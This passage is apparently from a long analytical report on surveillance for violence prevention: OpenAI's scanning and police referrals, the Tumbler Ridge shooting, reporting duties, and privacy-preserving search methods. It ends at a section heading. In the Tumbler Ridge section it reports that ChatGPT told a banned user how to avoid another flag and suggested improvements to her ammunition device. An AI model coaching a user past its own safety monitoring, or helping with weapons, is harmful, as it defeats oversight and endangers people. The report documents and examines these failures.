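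*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) proposes a system that would follow people's public and online statements over time and help analysts decide whom to investigate. Evidence that builds up over months could be stronger than any single message. But a person's statements aren't independent, since someone who is angry for a year produces a year of similar statements. Awni Etaywe, who studies the language of extremists, says in a notice from Charles Darwin University that language models so far have "an investigative but not evidential value". An alert can justify a closer look but can't establish what the person intends.

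### How the errors show up in practice

False alarms often first appear as a backlog of alerts to review. American banks have to monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the government. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4 per cent of the reports. That figure probably understates how often the reports were used, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators sometimes search old reports without telling the bank. Even so, bank staff spent a great deal of time on alerts that led to nothing.

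Laws can make the backlog worse. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a legal duty to report would encourage AI companies to send police many ambiguous cases out of caution. Companies that already refer users to police voluntarily, as OpenAI does, could face the same pressure. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) adds that if reviewers mistake fiction, jokes or venting for threats, people who need help may stop asking for it.

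Staff can miss a real warning when they have many reports to handle. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's public tip line that Nikolas Cruz owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The line handled more than a million calls and online tips a year, and its staff didn't pass this one to the local office. Five weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had the information it needed, and many more false alarms on the same line would have made such a mistake more likely.

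Published figures can hide all of this when they leave out the denominator. The intelligence agencies' list of 54 successes didn't show how many leads went nowhere, and it looked less impressive once the Board asked what the telephone records had contributed to each success. Counting flags as cases also misleads. In the audit of hostility towards chatbots, one set of detectors flagged 3 per cent of users' messages, but correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.9 per cent. Accuracy is even more misleading for rare events, because if one person in a million is a plotter, a program that never flags anyone is 99.9999 per cent accurate.

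A mandate for such a system should require the operator to publish how many people the system searched, how many it flagged, how many of those cases proved real and how many real cases it missed. For preventive policing, the last two are hard to establish. If police stop someone early, nobody learns whether that person would have carried out an attack, so a successful intervention and a false alarm can look the same. Missed plots don't come to light unless someone carries them out.

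Covert tests can measure some of the errors that ordinary operation hides. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Years of screening every passenger had not revealed this weakness, because almost nobody had been trying to bring a bomb on board.

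## What happened when AI companies scanned conversations for planned violence

OpenAI scans conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, for signs that a user is planning violence. The software checks about 1.2 billion people's conversations each week, without prior suspicion of anyone. It covers only what they tell the chatbot, which is far less than Bostrom's tag would capture. OpenAI's record still shows how a protector responds to a warning. In the best-known case, the software flagged a user eight months before she killed eight people.

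### How OpenAI decides whom to report

The procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, has five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and AI models that reason about what a message means.
2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation, along with the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time.
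3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a breach of the rules, which can lead OpenAI to close the account, or passes the case on.
4. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

The software therefore scans every conversation on the service, but most go no further, some reach a reviewer, and very few reach the police. OpenAI's staff and contractors also read chats for other reasons, however. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. A user who accepts the scanning because they believe only software will see an innocent chat is therefore mistaken.

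In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. The 2026 version still requires the risk to be imminent, but OpenAI now calls its criteria flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The main change is in how much evidence of imminence reviewers need. Someone who describes shootings for months without naming a date could have fallen below the old threshold and might now be above it.

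### What other companies say they do

Other large companies' published rules mostly permit them to report threats but don't require it. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information that it reasonably believes could prevent a death or serious physical injury, for example in a bomb threat or school shooting. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says in its privacy policy that it may disclose personal data when necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Anthropic has also said it keeps conversations flagged by its safety software for up to two years, and the software's scores for up to seven. Meta says it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm.

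Rules this broad let a company stay silent about almost any particular user, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken them. OpenAI is easier to study because it has described the stages of its process, and journalists, courts and a public inquiry have since examined one of its decisions.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on the same newspaper, adds that some of them thought the messages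 were a sign of real violence to come. Managers decided against telling the police, and OpenAI closed the account.

Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, later explained the decision to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport. He testified that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

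Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't connect with the first. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites an investigation by the American magazine Mother Jones, which reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a real, famous shopping mall. On the second account, according to the magazine, ChatGPT told her she could avoid another flag by presenting scenes as fiction and leaving out real places. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes a later Mother Jones report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements.

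On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother, her half-brother, five pupils and an education assistant, and wounded 27 other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. By 21 February the press had reported the earlier ban, for example in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new guidelines. David Eby, the province's premier at the time, called this "cold comfort", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

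### Cases that OpenAI did refer

A 25-year-old man in Florida wrote to ChatGPT in detail about kidnapping, raping and killing his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild. The software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which told investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave the man eight years' probation, barred him from contacting the woman or owning a gun, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

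This was an easier case than Tumbler Ridge. The man had threatened a particular woman, so his messages would probably have met the 2025 threshold as well. From the published accounts, Van Rootselaar appears to have described violence without saying when she would commit it.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a case in which Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

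His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*, a brief online digest, reports the same omission in the Florida case. Withholding the replies reduces disclosure but can mislead a court, so a fuller record may be fairer to a suspect than a more private one. For example, a man who spends an hour answering a chatbot's questions about a story he is inventing looks much worse if nobody can see the questions.

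Courts and police acted in both cases, which suggests that people outside the company took the threats seriously, but not that either man would have carried them out.

### What 200 referrals a quarter can tell anyone

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Before the policy changed, it typically made about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint. The new rate, about 800 a year, is about 27 to 53 times the old one. The looser threshold probably explains much of the rise, though more users, better software or more threats may also have contributed.

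Two hundred referrals among 1.2 billion weekly users is one for every 6 million users. That ratio is consistent with reporting only the clearest threats or with missing nearly all of them. If ChatGPT's users killed at the world's average rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people a year, they would kill about 15,000 people every quarter. Even if each referral had prevented a killing, that would be only about one in 75 of those deaths. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of the world, and many killers plan nothing or tell a chatbot nothing. Still, most killings are probably beyond the reach of a system that depends on people typing their plans.

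OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Its evidence, according to Rijo, was a pair of links to news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. To judge the claim, an outsider would need several figures that OpenAI did not give:

| Missing figure | What it would help to judge |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts flagged, and accounts that staff read | How many innocent people's conversations reviewers see |
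| People referred, by country and type of threat | Whether 200 referrals means 200 people, and which police forces had to act |
| What police found in each case | Precision |
| Attackers whom OpenAI flagged but didn't refer, or never flagged | How many real cases the system misses, and at which stage |
| Time from flag to decision | Whether reviewers can keep up |
| Earlier quarters, counted the same way | Whether the rise reflects policy or danger |

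OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and data supporting OpenAI's findings, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

OpenAI has more experience reporting child sexual abuse material, which it sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports and forwards them to police. In its report on the first half of 2025, OpenAI warned that several reports may concern the same user or image. It has also released test results for a new image classifier, which flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding as many abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image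 classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026).

Violence is harder to measure this way, because a reviewer can recognise an abusive image but can't confirm that someone will attack. Police could still tell OpenAI whether they found a weapon, a named victim or a teenager writing a story, and OpenAI could publish the totals.

### Too little observation, or poor decisions after it

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software found the account, people read the messages, and some of them wanted to call the police. British Columbia's government therefore blames the decision not to call, and asserts in its lawsuit that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

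According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*, the police had once seized guns from Van Rootselaar over concerns about her mental health, and doctors had treated her in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. OpenAI's reviewers presumably couldn't see any of that, and the police couldn't see her conversations. Talk of gun violence is much stronger evidence when it comes from someone whose guns the police have taken away than when it comes from a stranger. If OpenAI had called the police, the call would have connected her history with her conversations. OpenAI would have had to disclose one account it had already read, without monitoring anyone else more closely.

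It is less certain that the call would have prevented the attack. The police had already intervened, and she still obtained weapons, including a gun that nobody had traced. Eight months passed between the flag and the killings. Officers might have visited in June, found no immediate danger and left.

OpenAI's managers had reasons for caution apart from this case. The company argued that officers arriving unannounced can badly distress a young person and their family. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates for hours at a time. He uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, Mint reported that employees knew of no violence by him since. Judging by the published descriptions, his conversations were at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, so a rule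 that led OpenAI to report her would very probably have led it to report him.

Whether it would be reasonable to report all such users depends on how many there are and how few of them attack. Suppose that each attacker would kill eight people and that police contact stops half of would-be attackers. If one reported user in 100 would otherwise have attacked, then 100 reports would save four lives on average and lead to 99 needless visits. I think most people would accept that, provided the visits were gentle. If the figure were one in 10,000, saving four lives would take 9,999 needless visits, and some would go badly. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to estimate the real figure, because it can check which of the users it banned for violent content later appeared in the news or in a police request.

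Part of the failure did come from too little observation, since OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar and then failed to notice that she had come back. But she was already a known risk, so this gives little support to the case for watching everyone. Linking a new account to a banned one means looking harder at people the company already has grounds to suspect. But it requires some way of recognising them, such as a telephone number or payment card, and that could mean asking every new user to identify themselves.

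ChatGPT's replies were another failure. If the reports are accurate, the chatbot helped her avoid detection and improve ammunition equipment. Refusing would not have required any report to the police. According to HeadTopics, the Southport Inquiry heard that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks in tests by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, while other models refused 80 per cent.

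OpenAI announced limits of this kind in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on hurting people. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence. In a case like the one in Texas, telling a parent might be a better first step than sending an officer, unless the parent is the danger.

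### Whether planners will move elsewhere

Anyone who knows that OpenAI scans conversations can use something else. Developers of open-weight models publish their models, so people can run them on their own computers, where no company sees what they type. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, raised the threat from such models at the Southport Inquiry. The inquiry also reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI. The cases involved eleven different models, so attackers already use several services.

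If the people who plan violence most carefully stop using ChatGPT, scanning will mostly catch people who are careless, impulsive or not serious, while the company goes on checking everyone else. Scanning private messages on people's phones would reach some of the people who left, but it would invade privacy much more. A fall in referrals would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people were planning attacks or that fewer of those planning attacks were using ChatGPT.

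But many people who plan violence aren't careful about it. More than half of the attackers in the FBI's study had told somebody what they intended. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her, though she could have gone to a competitor. The man in Florida typed his threats into a service whose owner had publicly said it might report them. People confide in a chatbot partly because it answers well and is already on their phone, so a model that is harder to set up may not replace it. The publicity around these cases could change that, but nobody has yet measured whether it has.

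### Lawsuits and duties to report

The Tumbler Ridge families sued OpenAI in California, alleging wrongful death and negligence, among other things. By early September 2026, 37 lawsuits had been filed, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

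OpenAI also tried in court to keep the records secret, but on 8 December 2026 a federal judge ordered their release, with instructions for making weapons and some names removed. The company had relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts what providers may disclose of their customers' messages, and the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. Even where the law does apply, it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The judge called ChatGPT's replies to the shooter a central issue in the lawsuits, so secrecy would have protected OpenAI as well as the privacy of a dead user.

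In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI, partly over a shooting at Florida State University, according to the OECD's *Florida Investigates OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in FSU Shooting* (2026). In October the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others and had helped people plan mass shootings.

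Canadian leaders have called for new rules on how AI companies handle threats, and British Columbia has pressed the federal government to change the Criminal Code. The provincial government that began this campaign lost an election in the autumn. On 19 November Sharma, who was leaving office, asked the incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the campaign and the lawsuit.

Some duties to report danger already exist elsewhere. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether chatbot conversations count as hosted content. Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* judgment, psychotherapists in California who conclude that a patient poses a serious danger to someone have had to take reasonable steps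 to protect that person. But therapists know their patients and have perhaps a few dozen each, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only the text and work for a company with more than a billion users.

Both of these duties begin when someone learns of a danger. Neither requires anyone to look for one, and the European law expressly rules out a general obligation to monitor. A duty of this kind would give a company a reason to watch less, since it would have nothing to report if it read no conversations. A duty to search would remove that incentive by making universal scanning compulsory. Either kind of duty could add to the ambiguous referrals that CIGI warned about.

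A narrower rule could apply when a company's own reviewers close an account because the user appeared to be planning violence against other people. The company would have to record why it did or didn't tell the police, and an outside body would check a sample of those decisions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, this would have opened the managers' June 2025 decision to outside review without anyone reading more conversations. A company could still avoid the rule by recording a vaguer reason for closing an account, so the outside body would need to sample ordinary bans as well.

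## Detecting danger while revealing little else

Whenever OpenAI's software wrongly flags a conversation, a stranger reads what an innocent user wrote. More accurate software would make that rarer, but a company can also limit what the stranger sees. For some searches, cryptography lets investigators find the person they want without collecting readable records about anyone else.

### Whether more security has to mean less privacy

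In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel complained that debates about surveillance focus on how much privacy to give up for security. He accepted that this trade-off exists, but described another between security and accountability. If an agency publishes its rules for choosing whom to search, it may help people get around them, but if it keeps the rules secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or accurate. He thought technology could ease both trade-offs. He argued that even people who don't care about privacy should want this, because the public would never accept cameras in every home.

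Much of his optimism rested on automation. Software can blur faces in police body-camera footage before anyone watches it and can keep a more reliable log than a human analyst. Auditors can measure the error rate of a program that makes thousands of decisions, but they can't easily measure how often one officer's suspicions prove right. Courts could then have an informed argument about what false positive rate is too high to justify a search.

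Garfinkel added that auditors can often read a program's source code. Reading the code is less useful for the AI models that now do much of this work, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than written rules. Auditors can still measure such a model's errors, although rare events are hard to test for.

His less obvious claim was that a searcher can analyse data without collecting it. The main tool for this is secure multiparty computation, which is cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many stabbing victims they treated in total, but none wants to reveal its own figure:

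1. Hospital A treated 12 victims. It splits 12 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 40, −75 and 47. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
2. Hospitals B and C do the same with their own figures, 9 and 20.
3. Each hospital adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the sum.
4. The three sums add up to 41, which is the true total.

No hospital sees enough pieces to work out another's figure. Real systems choose the pieces from a fixed range so that a single piece reveals nothing. More elaborate versions can, in theory, perform any computation on hidden data.

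Garfinkel also mentioned a protocol that compares what companies report buying with what their suppliers report selling, and shows the tax office only the discrepancies. He believed the Estonian government had used it to find fraud. A 2015 paper on such a system by Dan Bogdanov and colleagues describes a prototype that Estonia's tax board evaluated, which is weaker evidence than regular use.

### Structured transparency

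In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) later named the general idea "structured transparency". They say a system has it to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the totals but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

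They divide the task into five parts. The examples here apply each part to a search of telephone records.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a search of telephone records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't see it | Police computers compare records that no officer can read |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to other facts | The list of matches doesn't give away who else was nearby |
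| Input verification | The information comes from the stated source | The telephone company has signed the records |
| Output verification | The computer ran the agreed computation | An auditor can confirm that the search matched the warrant |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The search needs a court's key as well as the police's |

The hospitals achieved input privacy but only limited output privacy. Hospital A can subtract its 12 from the total and learn that the other two treated 29 victims between them. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can work out A's exactly. Cryptography during the calculation can't prevent this, because the hospitals infer these figures from the total itself. Differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results, can limit such leaks.

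Trask and colleagues name three obstacles to controlling information by ordinary means. The copy problem is that someone who receives information can usually do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. A doorman who needs to know only that a customer is old enough also sees the other details on the driving licence. The customer couldn't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because it would prove nothing without the rest of the card. The recursive oversight problem is that someone appointed to prevent misuse may learn even more than the people they supervise. Bostrom's Panopticon has this problem, since every human supervisor who checks on the freedom officers is another person who can see the feeds.

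A sequel, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), added the edit problem, in which a recipient can't tell whether the holder altered information before passing it on. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer had a similar complaint about receiving only his client's half of a conversation.

Trask and colleagues think that cryptography can help a lot with bundling and oversight, because it can prove a single fact without revealing others and let an auditor test data without reading it. They doubt that anyone can ever fully solve the copy problem. They also warn that these tools are morally neutral. A secret police force could use them to identify every member of a banned church while learning nothing about anyone else. This would satisfy all five parts of the structured transparency framework, which can enforce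 a mandate precisely but can't show that the mandate is good.

### Intersection warrants

The best-developed example for policing comes from the case of the High Country Bandits, two robbers who held up a series of banks in Arizona and Colorado in 2009 and 2010. FBI agents obtained records of the phones that had been near three of the banks at the times of the robberies. They received about 150,000 numbers and looked for any that appeared on all three lists. According to Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals*, two numbers did.

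The search worked, but the FBI also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposed a way to find the matching numbers without exposing the rest, and *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) improved it. According to the 2016 paper, only one phone matched in the original case, and outsiders don't know whether the FBI kept, investigated or shared the other numbers.

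Their protocol divides control among several institutions. In the version that Quartz described, these are the FBI, the court that authorises the search, and a legislative body that oversees surveillance. The protocol uses two kinds of encryption. ElGamal encryption includes randomness, so the same phone number looks different each time. Pohlig–Hellman encryption has no randomness, so with the same keys the same number always produces the same code. The search works like this:

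1. A repository stores the phone records in encrypted form. Each phone number has one ElGamal layer for each institution, so nobody can read the numbers or spot matches.
2. The institutions agree which lists the warrant covers and retrieve them.
3. Each institution in turn removes its own ElGamal layer and adds a Pohlig–Hellman layer, using a temporary key. The other institutions' layers hide the numbers while it works.
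4. Once all three have finished, only Pohlig–Hellman layers remain, and a phone that was near all three banks has the same code on all three lists.
5. The institutions count the codes that appear on every list.
6. If there are far more matches than they expected, any one institution can delete its temporary key. Nobody can then read the codes, and investigators have to ask for a narrower warrant.
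7. Otherwise, each institution removes its layer from the matching codes only, which reveals those phone numbers and no others.

The institutions can swap the layers of encryption because the order of the operations doesn't matter. Pohlig–Hellman, for instance, encrypts a number by raising it to a secret power. Cubing 5 and then squaring the result gives 15,625, and so does squaring first and then cubing. The real system uses very large numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which makes it impractical to recover the original number without the keys.

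The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records on three servers. The second took 10.5 minutes, mainly because each server processed eight streams of records at once and had better hardware. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that lasts days. At the faster speed, about 14,000 records a minute, processing one record for each of the world's 8 billion people would take three servers more than a year.

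The protocol limits who sees the records, but it doesn't make a match more reliable. Few innocent people would have been near three banks in separate towns at the time of each robbery. But if the robberies took place in one city of a million people, and each list held a random 5 per cent of residents, about 125 people (1,000,000 × 0.05³) would appear on all three lists by chance. The institutions would see this from the count in step 5 before anyone learned a name.

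Segal and colleagues also adapted the method to contact chaining, the kind of search that the NSA ran on its bulk telephone records. If each person has 30 contacts, a search three steps out from a suspect reaches about 27,000 people. A single call to a popular pizza restaurant can link the suspect to everyone else who ordered there. In the adapted protocol, the telephone companies keep their own records and jointly produce an encrypted list of the suspect's extended contacts. Investigators can't read that list, but they can find numbers that also appear on another list, such as phones near a crime. In tests, the companies' part took under two minutes for 27,000 entries.

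#### Objections to the method

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford, two of the designers, answer their critics. Some critics say that governments will never accept such limits, or that a compliant judge would set them too high to restrain anything. Feigenbaum and Ford admit that surveillance works this way at present, but they think voters and courts could change it. They cite their test results in reply to critics who call the protocols too slow. Others object that agencies won't pay to store records in a special format that supports only one kind of search. Feigenbaum and Ford reply that intersecting lists is already routine police work and so a sensible place to start.

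They take more seriously the objection that officials could misrepresent the research. An agency might tell legislators that cryptographers had proved mass surveillance harmless, when the cryptographers had shown only how to do a few searches privately. Agencies that came to depend on phone records might also resist new networks that didn't create them. In Quartz's report, the security consultant Eleanor Saitta said the 2014 paper in effect endorsed too much surveillance, and argued that governments should have less access in the first place. Ford replied that anyone who denied that large collections of data were here to stay was "living in a fantasy land".

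If police are going to make these searches anyway, the protocol is clearly better than giving them 150,000 phone numbers. But it only shows where phones have been, so a legislator should not accept it as evidence that software could privately find out what people intend.

### Finding members of a group in a network

Sometimes investigators know one member of a dangerous group and want to find the others. Kearns, Roth and colleagues, in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), designed a way to do this while limiting what the results reveal about everyone else. They divide the population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infection, and a protected group of everyone else. The searcher can see who is in contact with whom but must investigate a person to learn which group they belong to, and can investigate only a limited number of people.

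The algorithm searches as follows:

1. Start with a known member and investigate that person's contacts. If any of them is a member, investigate their contacts too, and continue until no contacts of known members remain. This finds the whole of the first member's cell, meaning everyone linked to that member by an unbroken chain of members.
2. To look for another cell, score everybody not yet investigated by how close they are to the known members, for example by counting shared contacts.
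3. Add random noise to each score.
4. Investigate people in order of their noisy scores until one proves to be a member, then return to step 1.

An ordinary search would not add noise. Suppose Alice is innocent but knows both a convicted terrorist and an undiscovered one. Her friendships raise the undiscovered terrorist's score, so his arrest might let an observer infer that someone like Alice connects the two men. With enough noise, the police could easily have found him without her friendships. Step 1 needs no noise because it finds the same members no matter whom the innocent people know.

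The noise provides a form of differential privacy. The search makes any outcome that an innocent person might fear, such as an employer guessing whom she knows, at most e^ε times as likely as it would be if her contacts were completely different. Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the risk multiplier. The searcher chooses the privacy parameter ε, and a smaller value means more noise and stronger protection. Each additional cell found weakens that protection, so finding k cells gives a risk multiplier of e^((k−1)ε).

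In the experiments ε was 0.05, so finding four cells would multiply a risk by at most e^0.15, or about 1.16. A 1 per cent risk would rise to no more than 1.16 per cent. This limit on the multiplier would pass 2 at the fifteenth cell.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, a 2015 version of the same work, describes tests on two real networks. One contained 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and the other contained 956,043 researchers, linked if they had written a paper together. Neither had a real group to look for, so Kearns and colleagues generated targeted groups with a random spreading process. They ran the private algorithm 200 times on each setting and compared it with the ordinary version:

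| Structure of the targeted group | How the private search did |
| --- | --- |
| One cell much larger than the rest | Found almost as many members as the ordinary search, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17 |
| Several fairly large cells | Fell further behind, because it spent more of its budget looking for new cells |
| Only small cells | Found few members, as did the ordinary search |

The risk multiplier stayed below 2 in all three settings. The results support using the method against organised groups, though real terrorists may not be linked the way the simulated groups were. The method would do little against the lone attackers at the centre of Bostrom's argument.

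The guarantee limits only what outsiders can infer from the list of people the search identifies; the searcher already holds everybody's contacts. It assumes that the investigations are secret. If officers interview someone's neighbours, their choice of that person may itself reveal something. The investigations also intrude on innocent people, and Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm provides more privacy of information but requires more intrusion.

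They also point out that investigating everyone in the population would satisfy their definition of privacy perfectly, with ε equal to zero, because the search would never use anybody's contacts. They reject this approach because of its cost and because a society may find it indefensible. Since total surveillance can satisfy a formal definition of privacy, the value of a mathematical guarantee depends on which information it protects, and from whom.

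### Client-side scanning

The telephone searches use records that companies already hold. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted and sent. It appeals to governments because end-to-end encryption prevents messaging companies from reading users' messages, so the messages can be checked only on the sender's or recipient's device.

#### Apple's design

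In August 2021 Apple announced an elaborate version that would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple planned it like this:

1. Child-protection organisations would supply codes computed from known abuse images. Apple would use only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied.
2. Every phone would receive the list in a disguised form that its owner couldn't read.
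3. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute a similar code, compare it with the list and attach the encrypted result. The phone itself wouldn't learn whether the photo matched.
4. Apple would be unable to open any of these results until an account had about 30 matches.
5. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If the photos showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house.

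In Apple's tests, three of 100 million harmless images falsely matched the list. Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have a one-in-ten chance of a single false match and, if errors were independent, almost no chance of 30. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. Within weeks, however, researchers had made pairs of different images that produced the same code, so someone might deliberately make an innocent photo match. Apple had planned a second check on its servers to catch such cases.

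Apple's design was restrained compared with other systems. Companies that scan photos on their own servers can see all of them, whereas Apple would have seen only the matches, and only once there were many. But the announcement caused an outcry, and Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, a concern close to what critics had raised in 2021.

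#### The objections in *Bugs in our Pockets*

Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and ten other computer security experts made the fullest case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They described it as bulk interception, because the software examines everyone's content, even though it works automatically and on separate devices. They argued that:

- Nothing technical limits the list to abuse images. A government could require a company to add political leaflets, and the software would look for them in the same way.
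- Users can't check the list, because the codes hide what the images show and publishing the images would be a crime.
- Scanning software on every device gives hackers, hostile states and abusive partners another thing to exploit.
- Determined criminals can find ways around it, so the people most worth catching may escape.

Apple's requirement that two organisations supply each code partly answered the first objection. It would stop one government from secretly adding an image, but two governments could still cooperate, or one could require additions by law. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials in British signals intelligence, wrote in 2022 that they knew of no reason why client-side scanning couldn't work safely in many situations. The disagreement is mostly about whether institutions would keep the list to its original purpose, which cryptographers can't settle.

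Scanning also changes who controls a device. A search warrant lets police enter a particular home, whereas client-side scanning puts a search tool on everyone's device and lets whoever maintains the list decide what it looks for. The threshold of 30 matches protects users from the system's mistakes but doesn't limit what can go on the list.

#### How often reports are wrong

Police figures show that many reports from companies that scan for abuse material do not concern a crime. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house in 2024, and 99,375 of them, or 48 per cent, described nothing criminal under German law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained figures for 4,192 reports that reached Irish police in 2020. Police confirmed abuse material in 852 of them, about 20 per cent, and classed 471, about 11 per cent, as false positives. The rest fell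 into neither group. The council also found that police had kept the details of people they had cleared.

These figures show that an accurate match doesn't always produce a useful police report, and that wrong reports can leave a lasting record. They don't measure the accuracy of Apple's design. Almost all of the reports came from companies that scan content on their own servers, and some came from users or from software that looks for new images. A report can also be correct about an image that is legal in the country receiving the report.

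#### The European proposal

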